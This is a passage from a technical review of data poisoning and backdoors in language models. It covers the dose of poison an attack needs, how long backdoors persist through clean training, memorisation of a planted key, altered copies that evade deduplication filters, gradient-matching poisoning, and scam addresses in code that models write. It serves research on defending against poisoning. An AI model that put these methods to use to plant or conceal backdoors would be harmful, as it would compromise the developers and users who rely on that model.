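The formula also suggests why similar data can have opposite effects. Clean examples that resemble the trigger but call for a different response should weaken the backdoor. Safety training without the trigger may do little to a sleeper agent, because the model already behaves well on those prompts and so the gradient from this training is small.

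Two experiments support the first prediction. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and clean training on pairs of better and worse answers from a harmlessness dataset deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but it had no noticeable effect on their planted command, which was unrelated to refusing harmful requests.

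Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained a second backdoor with a known trigger into agents that already had one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two places, the original backdoor never survived intact. This is only indirect evidence about clean data, because the second round of training installed another backdoor.

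Surface similarity between the clean data and the planted examples is not enough to remove a planted sequence. Fan and colleagues paired every text canary with the same grey image and used that image in the refusal and factual-question data too. Recall stayed at 100% after training on those datasets and fell only after training on the screenshots, which did not include the grey image.

Lin and colleagues' trigger was a Python request in the style of the clean dataset, and the clean examples taught the model to answer such requests with other code. That similarity may well have helped to remove the key. Their explanation that the trigger was unlike the clean data is therefore doubtful.

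### Exact strings and broad behaviours

A single wrong token spoils an exact match, but that strict standard can't explain Lin and colleagues' result, because they counted every matching character and still found none. Exact strings also aren't consistently easier to remove than broad behaviors. Fan and colleagues' random strings and the fixed download command survived, while clean preference training removed the broad tendency to comply with harmful requests.

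The variety of the poisoned examples may matter more. Hu and colleagues compared documents that describe the link between trigger and command in many kinds of ordinary prose with documents that imitate a conversation. After all the clean training, the attack succeeded within 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the prose documents and 3.2% with the imitated conversations. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models forget facts sooner when the training data always states them in the same wording. The Gemini Nano key appeared in 200 identical copies, which may have made it easier to forget, but Fan and colleagues also repeated identical text and their canaries lasted.

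Attackers can also optimise a backdoor for persistence before they release a model. Zhan and colleagues found that this can make the backdoor survive clean training much more often.

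## The 250-document experiment: how much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker who poisons someone else's data has to teach the model a backdoor with whatever examples get into the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each were enough, and that the number hardly changed with the size of the model or its dataset. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. But the backdoor in the 2025 experiment only made the model output gibberish, which is much easier to teach than a chosen key.

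### Training 72 models from scratch

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data for each combination and repeated each setup with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

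Each poisoned document consists of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary openings with and without the trigger, sampled continuations at temperature 1 and compared their perplexity. High perplexity in this generated text means the attack succeeded, whereas high perplexity on a planted key means the model is unlikely to reproduce it. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

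The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
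| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the model had read. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. Extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model, and the attack worked about equally well.

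### Switching to German

Gibberish is a crude target, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They inserted three Latin-sounding words into ordinary text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. To save money, they continued training Pythia 6.9B from a checkpoint halfway through its original pretraining, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into one batch was less efficient, possibly because the model's weights are updated only once per batch.

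One test took far more than 250 poisoned examples. The researchers trained three checkpoints of the model, from early, middle and late pretraining, on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. In each case, the backdoor became strong after four batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 4,100 poisoned examples. Spreading the examples out would probably have lowered the figure.

The researchers tested the backdoor's precision with phrases similar to the trigger. Some poisoned models switched to German on these as well, but this error mostly disappeared during further pretraining on clean data. Without any trigger, the models stayed in English. Poisoning early in a training run may therefore suit an attacker, since later clean data makes the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

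Clean pretraining also slowly weakened the backdoor. After five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps. Success rates for three mixtures of clean and poisoned data all started close to 100% and then fell at different speeds. One that fell faster at first was higher than another after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. Supervised training on German questions with English answers removed the backdoor almost completely.

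### Poison counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a curve to the results, with n for the size of the dataset and k for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The curve only summarizes the range the researchers tested, and they warn that other formulas would fit too.

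GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate affected this number far more than the amount of clean data did. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

The number of poisoned examples can still be a poor predictor of whether an attack will work. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B for ten epochs on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, again with German responses as the target. Although the number of poisoned examples was the same throughout, none of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples ever produced German, while the three runs with batches of 256 peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%. This may be an unusual case, because the clean data consisted of number sequences and the effect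 vanished when general instructions replaced all of them.

### Any gibberish or one chosen string

The random tokens were different in every poisoned document, so the models in the main experiment had no string to memorise. They learned to spread their probability over many tokens after the trigger. To reproduce a planted key, a model must instead put most of its probability on one particular token at each position. A model that picked characters at random would have practically no chance of producing that key. The 250-document result is therefore very weak evidence of how many documents an attacker would need to plant a key.

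Hu and colleagues come closer to testing verbatim reproduction, since their planted command contains a fixed web address. Besides the file-path trigger, they tested a trigger made of ten rare punctuation marks, at three doses in 100 billion tokens of pretraining data. The document counts for the two larger doses are scaled up from the count for the smallest.

| Share of training tokens | Poisoned documents | Triggered prompts that produced the command within 32 samples |
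|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | About 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |

Each result comes from a single training run of a 4-billion-parameter model. The first two amount to about 14 and 8 of the roughly 1,000 test prompts, so the drop between them is probably noise. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so even 1.4% is a real effect. Still, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed had almost no practical effect. Part of this difference must come from the timing of the tests, because Hu and colleagues tested their models only after three stages of clean training.

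The trigger made a large difference too. At the 0.1% dose, averaged over three seeds, the punctuation trigger produced the command on 10.5% of prompts, while the file-path trigger produced it on 92.7%. Larger models were also easier to poison. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

Other work finds the opposite effect of size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters whose training data included public discussions slanted towards one of two entities. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with size. The models in the first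 study, like those of Hu and colleagues, are all much smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, so the 2026 experiments do little to settle whether the 250-document count holds for the largest commercial models.

### How many copies before a model recalls the text

If all 250 documents contained the same key, the attack would become an ordinary memorisation problem, which researchers have studied for longer. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) used random canaries to show that language models can memorise very rare strings early in training, before any overtraining. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) then reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that verbatim recall grows log-linearly with model size, number of copies and prompt length, so each tenfold increase in copies adds roughly the same number of percentage points to recall.

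Repetition in training data can sharply increase how often a model reproduces real personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to recover email addresses from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, a public training dataset. The attempts recovered only 3 of 1,806 addresses that appeared once, compared with 1,191 of 4,422 that appeared 50 times or more. The recovery rate changed little up to 13 occurrences, then rose quickly. For phone numbers, which are closer to random strings, the rate rose from 1.4% to 26.3%. Frequent addresses may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being easier to guess from a person's name.

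Controlled insertion avoids that problem because researchers choose at random which texts to repeat. The *Hubble* models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but exact recall did not differ from that of uninserted passages until 16 copies. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model.

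The biographies resemble a planted key more closely because each includes a random identifier. When an attacker supplied most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset got the missing details right almost every time after 16 copies. But that result combines many kinds of detail, and some of the tests only asked the model to choose from a list. Results for identifiers also differed from those for most other details, so this doesn't establish that 16 copies are enough for a random string.

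*Hubble* found a dilution effect that Souly and colleagues did not. With the same number of copies, its 8-billion-parameter model recalled less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The two experiments varied the clean data by similar factors, five and four, so the difference in results is more likely due to the kind of target. Producing gibberish may be so easy to learn that 250 examples are more than enough at either dataset size, while other training data interferes with memorizing exact text. For a planted key, the *Hubble* result is probably the better guide, so an attacker would need more copies in a larger dataset. If only the ratio of copies to total tokens mattered, matching 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would take about 2,400 in 15 trillion, though a larger model should need fewer.

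Results from the open models in *Apertus* (2025), with 8 and 70 billion parameters, are consistent with this. Their developers inserted book passages up to 128 times and found no verbatim recall, even after prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. The insertions were spread over some 12 trillion tokens, so 128 copies amount to about one per 100 billion tokens. The developers instead credit Goldfish loss, a training method that leaves certain tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model never learns an unbroken sequence. Both the low frequency and the training method could have contributed. Goldfish loss should work particularly well against a random key, because a model can't guess a skipped piece of the key from context, as it often can with an English word.

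Batch size matters in pretraining too. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that larger batches increased verbatim recall in 1-billion-parameter models, most of all for text that appeared more than 32 times. So even for a fixed model and dataset, the number of copies at which recall begins varies with batch size.

### A random string that production models recite

One random string has spread widely enough across the web that it can be used to test commercial models. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language model tests, includes a unique hexadecimal identifier in its files, with a request that developers leave any document containing it out of their training data. Later benchmarks and blog posts copied the identifier. It has 32 hexadecimal digits, or up to 128 bits, which is more than the 95 bits of a random 16-character key.

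Two posts on the forum LessWrong report that production models can recite the canary string. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro does so reliably. The follow-up, *reasons to care about canary strings*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as earlier cases. Forum posts are informal evidence, but anyone can repeat the test, and a model could not guess 128 random bits. The test is valid only if the model isn't looking the string up on the web.

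The developers' accounts fit the Gemini result better than the Claude one. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter on the identifier but removes benchmark questions by other means. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it dropped documents carrying the identifier. It also acknowledges that some test material with unusual formatting got past its filters, which may be how the string stayed in the training data.

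The identifier shows that ordinary pretraining can unintentionally plant a string longer than an AES key needs to be. It doesn't show how many copies that takes, because nobody outside the companies knows how often the string occurred in their data. The string usually follows the same sentence about benchmark data, which gives a model a consistent cue. An attacker could copy this pattern, but would have to either get other people to repeat the string or vary the text around it so that deduplication didn't remove most of the copies.

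### Was the Gemini Nano dose necessary?

By comparison, Lin and colleagues used an enormous dose, with 200 copies of one response and up to 100 passes through the data.

| Experiment | Target | Times the model saw the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Any gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | One download command | About 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts within 32 samples |
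| *Hubble*, 8 billion | A Wikipedia passage | 16 | First measurable exact recall |
| Lin and colleagues, 1.8 billion | A 100-character key | 2,000 to 20,000 | Full key at ranks 32 and 64 only |

Lin and colleagues never varied the number of copies, so the last row doesn't establish how many a 100-character key requires, and far fewer might have worked just as well. Their low learning rate probably raised the requirement, since in the GPT-3.5 Turbo tests a lower rate alone more than quadrupled the number of poisoned examples needed. Tan and colleagues' small adapter learned most of a random eight-digit number from only 48 presentations.

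The form of the poisoned example should also help the attacker. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes fine-tuning tests with canaries in which a model could strongly memorise a secret after very few repetitions when it appeared in the response but not in the prompt. The model can't copy such a secret from the prompt, so it can lower its loss only by storing it. The Gemini Nano key also appears only in the response.

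Researchers could test this directly with little compute. They could fine-tune the same model for three epochs on datasets with 5, 20, 50 and 200 copies of a 16-character key, at several learning rates, and record how many copies are needed before greedy decoding returns the whole key. Running the experiment in pretraining would take far more compute, but the training data for the *Hubble* models already includes random identifiers repeated a known number of times, so researchers could measure exact recall of those without training anything new.

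## Reproducing text that data filters did not find

Planting a sequence usually takes many copies of it, and developers already search their training data for repeated text, mostly to save computing and reduce accidental memorisation. Even the simplest filter for repeated text would have deleted 199 of the 200 identical poisoned pairs in the Gemini Nano dataset. But models can also learn a text from copies that differ, and one method taught models short secrets that never appeared in the data.

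### What duplicate filters remove

Deleting the duplicates might not have prevented the model from learning the key if the developer ran up to 100 passes through the data, as Lin and colleagues did. The model could still have trained on the one remaining pair 100 times, about twice as often as Tan and colleagues' adapter trained on the random numbers it mostly learned. With three passes, the model would train on the pair only three times and probably learn little of the key.

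The simplest filter computes a short code, called a hash, from each training example and deletes any example whose hash has already come up. A single extra comma changes the hash, so this finds only exact copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, developed two methods that find more duplicates. One looks for runs of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document. To avoid comparing every pair of documents, the program joins the dataset into one string and sorts all the string's endings alphabetically, which puts repeated passages next to each other. In C4, a dataset of 360 million web documents, such runs made up 7.18% of the tokens. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred more than 61,000 times.

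Their other method finds near-duplicates, such as two travel advertisements that differ only in the destination and the dates. It treats each document as a set of 5-grams and compares two documents by their Jaccard index:

J = (number of 5-grams in both) / (number of 5-grams in either)

A technique called MinHash estimates J from a small selection of hashed 5-grams. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the chance that the program picks out a pair for closer comparison is

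1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This comes to 99.5% when J is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7 and 0.04% when it is 0.5. One changed token can alter five 5-grams, so J falls much faster than the share of matching tokens.

Deduplication reduces accidental memorisation. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the filtered data output memorised text about a tenth as often. But neither method is well suited to finding a short random key. A 16-character key takes up about eight tokens, so the 50-token rule can catch it only as part of a longer repeated passage, and the Jaccard index of two documents depends almost entirely on the text around the key. Lee and colleagues found the same limit in a dataset of single news sentences. 90% of the sentences were shorter than 50 tokens, so the 50-token rule couldn't flag those even when they were identical.

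Deduplicating whole documents also had no effect in a simulated attack through web comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes replacing real comments in stored web pages with poisoned ones and running the pages through an open data pipeline. Of the pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter, and deduplication didn't change that figure, probably because pages with similar comments differ in everything else. With their original comments, 7.2% of pages passed. The poison therefore made little difference to the filters, which were removing low-quality pages in general.

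Developers use n-gram filters to keep test questions out of training data. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 tokens when it prepared GPT-3, and Meta used runs of eight for Llama 3. Such a filter needs a list of texts to look for, and a defender who doesn't know the planted key can't put it on the list. An n-gram search becomes useful once a suspicious string has turned up in a model's output and someone wants to trace its source.

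### Completing text after its removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues tested n-gram filtering under ideal conditions, in which the defender knows exactly what to remove. They trained models with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case where greedy decoding returned the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 25 tokens for 151,598 documents.

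Liu and colleagues deleted these 50-token sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. The weakest filter deleted only exact copies. Stronger filters deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run of tokens with any sequence on the list. The results below are for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Shared run that led to deletion | Training tokens deleted | Sequences still completed | Example of a survivor |
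|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 0.05% | 40.1% | A genealogy website's standard introduction |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% | The clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% | A list of consecutive weekdays and dates |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% | The ten times table |

Most of the texts that survived the weaker filters had near-duplicates in the data. Liu and colleagues searched for close matches to a few randomly chosen survivors and found them in every case. The data still contained the Sixth Amendment, for instance, in versions with slightly different wording and punctuation. As the filter got stricter, more of the survivors were patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as the alphabet or a list of US states. Models trained on different data could also complete a growing share of the survivors. Liu and colleagues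 found no case in which a model had reconstructed an unusual text from nothing.

A random key has no natural variants and no pattern, so if a filter removed every full and partial copy, a retrained model would have nothing to rebuild it from. The filter would also remove much less of the training data. Deleting every shared 5-gram removed 31% because the list held more than 150,000 sequences full of common phrases. Five tokens of a random key cover about ten characters, which can take roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ values, so a match would almost certainly come from a copy of the key. A search for a known key should therefore use a much shorter run than the usual 13 or 50 tokens.

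Chance also had a large effect on which deleted texts the models could still complete. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on the data without exact copies. Each model completed about 41% of the deleted sequences, but only 23% of the sequences were completed by all five. A developer who retrains once and finds that the model no longer completes a text could get a different result from the next run. Liu and colleagues see this as a wider warning, because researchers usually treat retraining without a text as the best possible way to make a model forget it.

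### Learning a text from altered copies

Near-duplicates had accidentally allowed models to reproduce deleted texts, so Liu and colleagues tried to produce the same effect on purpose. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each: part of a newspaper article, a social media post and a company announcement. A program wrote up to 2,000 altered versions of each text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions, then gave the models the first half of the real text and had them continue it using greedy decoding.

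Replacing scattered tokens with random ones worked very well, even with the smallest model. Randomly changing capitalisation generally worked too, because a tokeniser often splits the same word differently when its capitals change. A mixture of the two was harder to learn, and small models failed on it more often. Short excerpts surrounded by random tokens mostly failed, and only some models succeeded with longer excerpts. Under the same settings, larger models generally did better and tended to need fewer training steps.

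The random replacements differ between versions, but the correct token recurs at its position, so over many versions it is the best prediction. Liu and colleagues see this as a problem for Goldfish loss, the training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. If the data contains several versions of a text with different gaps, the model can learn from one version what is missing in another.

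The experiment is less demanding than the word "verbatim" in the title suggests. Liu and colleagues counted a completion as successful if its edit similarity to the original was above 90%, so about 50 of the roughly 500 characters in the second half could be wrong. Some completions matched exactly, but in the capitalisation tests they ignored letter case, which matters for a key though not for a web domain. The targets were also English prose, so the models could use grammar and meaning to fill gaps, which they couldn't do with a random key. The method might well work for keys, because the correct characters would still recur across the altered versions, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

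Altering the copies may also keep a human reader from recognizing the target text, but the reader will still see that something is wrong with a page of random tokens or erratic capitals.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation. They placed canaries of 100 tokens in the training data of four open models, the largest being Microsoft's Phi-2. For each kind of alteration, they calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered copies, then divided by the number of altered copies. A value of 1 means an altered copy contributes as much as an exact one, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

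| Alteration to a 100-token canary | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

These values come from membership inference, though Shilov and colleagues found similar effects when they tested whether greedy decoding approximately reproduced the canary. The paraphrases kept the meaning but scored lower than copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones. GPT-4o's paraphrases probably scored higher than Llama's because they reused more of the original wording. The effect depends on token overlap, so an attacker who needs an exact string gains little from text that only has the same meaning.

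Altered copies are also common in ordinary data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose developers had removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the data for similar ones. From this sample, they estimated that the whole dataset contained about 4,000 further versions of each sequence within 14 edits (insertions, deletions or replacements of a single token). Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave an average of 2,500 versions within 20 edits. Wikipedia articles on French communes are one source, because they share a template and differ only in the name and a few facts.

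### A secret that never appears in the data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models a response that appeared nowhere in their training data, even in altered copies. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that a company had trained on it. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response, then adds texts to the dataset that have a similar effect on the model's weights to training on that pair. The owner leaves out the pair itself because it would be an ordinary canary, which the company could find and delete. Later, the owner checks whether the company's model has learned to connect the prompt and the response.

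The method, called gradient matching, reverses the effect by which clean training weakens a backdoor. If the gradient of the loss on some other text, g_x, points in the same direction as the gradient of the loss on the secret response, g_s, training on that text makes the secret response more likely. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore searched for texts with a high cosine similarity between the two:

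cos(g_s, g_x) = (g_s · g_x) / (|g_s| |g_x|)

A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. The owner calculates the gradients on their own model and hopes the effect carries over to the company's model. It did carry over between models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and texts made with the largest model worked best on the smallest. However, all these models used the same tokeniser, and Bouaziz and colleagues don't know whether the method works across different tokenisers.

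They trained the models from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens, of which the poisoned texts made up less than 0.005%. To test a model, they supplied the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the dataset would pass this check for a random token with probability

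p = 20 / 49,136 ≈ 0.0004

Two passes out of two would happen by luck about once in six million tries. For N response tokens, the chance of k or more passes follows the binomial distribution:

P(k or more) = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four secret responses of five tokens each, Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned texts had undoubtedly changed the model. But the p-value measures how unlikely it is that so many tokens would pass the test without the poison, and is a poor measure of how well the model recalls the responses. If the test used the top 20 predictions, a p-value of that size means that about 17 of the 20 tokens passed and about three were not among the model's top 20 predictions.

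A token can also pass the check when the model would almost never output it. The 20th most likely token has a probability of at most 5%, and greedy decoding would never choose it. If all five tokens of a response pass, the response is still just one of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to pick a top-20 candidate at each position. As with perplexity, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step.

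Most of the responses were one or five tokens long, with some runs at ten. Five random tokens from this vocabulary carry 78 bits, not far below the 95 bits in a 16-character key, but the test is much easier to pass than exact recall. *Winter Soldier* is good evidence that a dataset can influence a model's response to a prompt that isn't in the dataset, but weak evidence that an attacker could plant a usable key this way. In the same experiments, inserting the secret directly was still the most effective way to teach it.

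The poisoned texts were also easy to spot, because they read like gibberish and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues add that a perplexity filter would remove them, but they report an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be normal for English prose. That figure may be the average loss per token, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400 and the filter would work.

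### What a clean search proves

If a developer searches a dataset for a text and finds no shared run of n tokens, the dataset may still contain copies with changes frequent enough to break up every such run. The model may also still be able to complete the text. A search for 50-token runs proves very little about a short key, because it can miss even exact copies of a key shorter than 50 tokens.

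The opposite inference, from a model's output to its training data, matters in court. Liu's (2025) conference slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, give the example of the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft, in which the newspaper presented passages that GPT-4 had completed. Given Liu and colleagues' second experiment, such a completion can't strictly prove that the exact text was in the training data. It is still strong evidence that a very similar text was, unless someone had a reason to plant altered copies.

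If a model reproduces a random key that it can't have copied or looked up, it must have learned the key in training. If a search of the training data then finds nothing, either the search required too long a matching run of text, the copies were altered, or the developer searched the wrong dataset. A downloaded model may have learned the key before the developer trained it on their own data.

### What filters could compare instead

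Shilov and colleagues suggest comparing passages by edit distance, which matches what models memorise much better than exact runs do. However, Liu and colleagues reported that their own edit-distance search took a great deal of computation, and they ran it for only a handful of sequences. The method suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, because a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples is small enough for a developer to compare every pair.

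Another option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Liu rejects this in the slides because it would take too much computation for trillions of tokens. It also seems a poor way to find a planted key, given how little the paraphrases contributed to memorisation. Two functions that do the same job but contain different keys would have almost identical embeddings, so the filter could delete many harmless examples along with the poisoned ones.

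A defender who doesn't know the target can look for examples that seem out of place. This would probably catch Bouaziz and colleagues' gibberish, but it works badly when the poison reads like normal data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Three anomaly detectors and a language model judging quality all did poorly, and most configurations found none of the poison. Without the repetition, the Gemini Nano response could be just as hard to find.

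Filters can do better when they look at patterns across the whole dataset. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranked examples by six features, including recurring text and the effect of erasing part of a caption, and removed those that looked suspicious in several rankings. Across 19 attack configurations, this removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The data consisted of images paired with text, and a text-only version would lose the features that compare the two.

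*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) picks out the most influential examples in a summarisation dataset, meaning those that most strongly affect the finished model, and then checks whether each summary agrees with its source in sentiment and facts. The first step might also pick out a planted key. The second step would need a replacement, because a function containing a random key has no source document to check it against. For this attack, a simple program could instead flag long random strings assigned to variables called `key`, though it would miss a key made of ordinary words.

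Developers can also consider where a text came from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* recommends treating user comments separately from the main text of a page, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. It also suggests comparing snapshots of the same page over time to find newly added text. These checks don't depend on recognising the poison, so an attacker couldn't evade them by altering the copies.

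The same work tested rewriting, in which a language model rephrases documents before training. This removed the signal from unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model output nonsense, but about two thirds of the planted factual claims survived. A planted key might be easier to remove than a claim, since changing one character spoils it. But a model asked to tidy up working code could just as easily copy the key unchanged, so developers would need to test rewriting on code that contains planted keys before relying on it.

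## Scam addresses in code written by production models

Commercial models sometimes write harmful web addresses that perhaps nobody planted. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a program that sent their wallet's private key to a scam address. Anyone who holds that key can spend everything in the wallet. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case and measures how often production models write scam addresses into code. It attributes the results to scam pages in the training data, but much of its evidence would look the same if the models were guessing addresses from the wording of the request.

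### The stolen wallet key

The user asked for a Python script to buy a particular token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, then a general script for the correct one, Solana. Neither was harmful. The user then specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular Solana trading site, and the next version put the private key into a request to the thieves' address. That version also had errors, so the user debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds and had several chances to notice where the key was going. The thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes after the final version ran.

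In an appendix, Chen and colleagues explain why this address was a likely answer. Pump.fun offered no official API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests) for buying tokens. The thieves had published documentation for a fake one, and its description contained almost every important word in the user's request. Honest third-party services exist but take more work to use. They never ask for a private key, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction.

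*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, reports that the thieves wrote blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories to promote the fake API, using GitHub accounts with profile pictures and believable activity. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. It believes the thieves designed the accounts to get into AI training data. That is possible, but the same material would also attract search engines and human programmers.

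The stolen key may have had nothing to do with training data. Adejumo reports in *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* that the scam domain was only two months old at the time. According to an editor's note that CryptoSlate added to the article, a "sources" section in the victim's screenshot suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, almost a year before the domain existed. If the victim was using that model, it can't have memorised the address. Chen and colleagues exclude addresses that come from search engines, so the incident that motivated their study probably falls outside its scope.

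### From scam pages to coding requests

To test models without web search, Chen and colleagues started from two public lists of scam sites, one from the wallet company MetaMask and one from the security company PhishFort. The lists held about 307,000 addresses, of which 28,570 still led to readable pages. A program extracted the visible text of each page, and a language model turned it into short coding requests on the same subject. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then answered the requests. These four models were released in 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers group them as 2024 models.

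Another program extracted every web address from the code and submitted each one to three services that detect malicious sites. Chen and colleagues counted an address as malicious if any service flagged it. Three of the researchers then read the requests that had led to malicious code and removed any that a programmer wouldn't plausibly send.

The 265,114 requests produced just over a million programs, and on average 4.24% of them contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. Those figures are for temperature 0. At 0.8, the two OpenAI models still wrote malicious addresses in 4.19% to 5.09% of programs.

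Every request was based on a scam page, so even 4.24% is not a rate for everyday programming. Each request was also meant to include several of the page's keywords and wording likely to lead a model to that page. None was designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, but the requests were far more likely than ordinary ones to involve scams.

Some addresses the detectors flagged were missing from the original lists. Chen and colleagues reported these to MetaMask, which confirmed 62 sites and added them to its list.

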